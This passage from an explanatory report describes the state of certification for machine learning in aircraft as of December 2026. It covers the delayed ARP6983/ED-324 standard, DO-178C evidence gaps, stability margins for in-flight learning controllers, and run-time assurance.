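The standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers the development and assurance of aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. The committee missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of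 the committee, now lists the document as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. Zakrzewski is the group's secretary.

Publishing the standard will not make it a rule. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the FAA recognises an industry document by issuing an advisory circular, which declares it one acceptable way to comply. Regulators can also apply a document to a single project through an issue paper at the FAA or a certification review item at EASA. A manufacturer could therefore agree on terms with a regulator for one aircraft before general guidance exists, but each agreement takes time and may not carry over to the next project.

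### The gaps in December 2026

For pre-trained networks, the largest gap is in linking requirements to training data. In a 2023 presentation, Collins Aerospace asked how developers can know that their requirements are complete and that their data represent all the conditions the network will meet. The F-15's wrong nozzle data are an early example. ED-324 is meant to fill this gap, but until the committee publishes it and regulators recognise it, developers have to agree on the necessary evidence for each project.

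DO-178C still relies on structural coverage and traceability. Collins Aerospace considers the coverage targets too easy to reach with a neural network and sees traceability to individual weights as irrelevant. Statistical tests and formal proofs can provide better evidence about the network's outputs, but neither establishes whether the requirements were right.

Since 2011, DO-178C and its formal methods supplement have allowed developers to replace some tests with proofs. They still have to show that a proof holds for the real aircraft and the software on board.

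The lack of a stability margin for learning controllers may be less of a legal obstacle than Jacklin's analysis suggests. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the American rules for transport aircraft set requirements for visible behaviour instead of gain and phase margins. For example, a rapid pitching oscillation must die away quickly, and the aircraft must return close to its original speed after a disturbance. Engineers can test those requirements directly on an adaptive aircraft. But a successful test applies only to the controller's weights at that moment, and without a margin engineers do not know how close the controller is to losing stability as it continues to learn.

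Measuring stability margins in flight would help, and NASA developed a method for doing this on its X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle. The method adds small movements to the elevator and rudder commands at chosen frequencies and calculates the margins from the response. Jacklin reports that the results agreed well with a detailed simulation. The method would need further work for a controller whose weights change during the measurement.

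Run-time assurance has made more progress towards standard practice. ASTM International, another standards body, published a practice in 2017 for limiting the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Such limits can protect against a poor pre-trained network as well as one that is still learning, provided a conventional backup can fly the aircraft.

Learning in flight remains the least developed area. EUROCAE's page lists eight documents from its AI group, and none of their titles mentions systems that keep learning in service. The group plans to publish an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in June 2027. Developers often train such systems in a simulator and then freeze the network, so the analysis may not cover a controller that learns in flight, like the F-15's.

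Recent uses of machine learning have also moved away from repairing a damaged aircraft's controls. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as examples. Fixed networks can do these tasks, so standards for such networks may be useful long before anyone agrees on how to approve learning in flight.

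In 2008, Jacklin knew of no adaptive flight controller that the FAA had approved for civil use, apart from those based on gain scheduling. In 2016, the FAA study found no controllers of the type it examined on commercial aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report in the US Department of Transportation's library, covers research from September 2021 to September 2024. It identifies flight control and collision avoidance as promising uses of machine learning, but still describes uncertainty about how to certify them.
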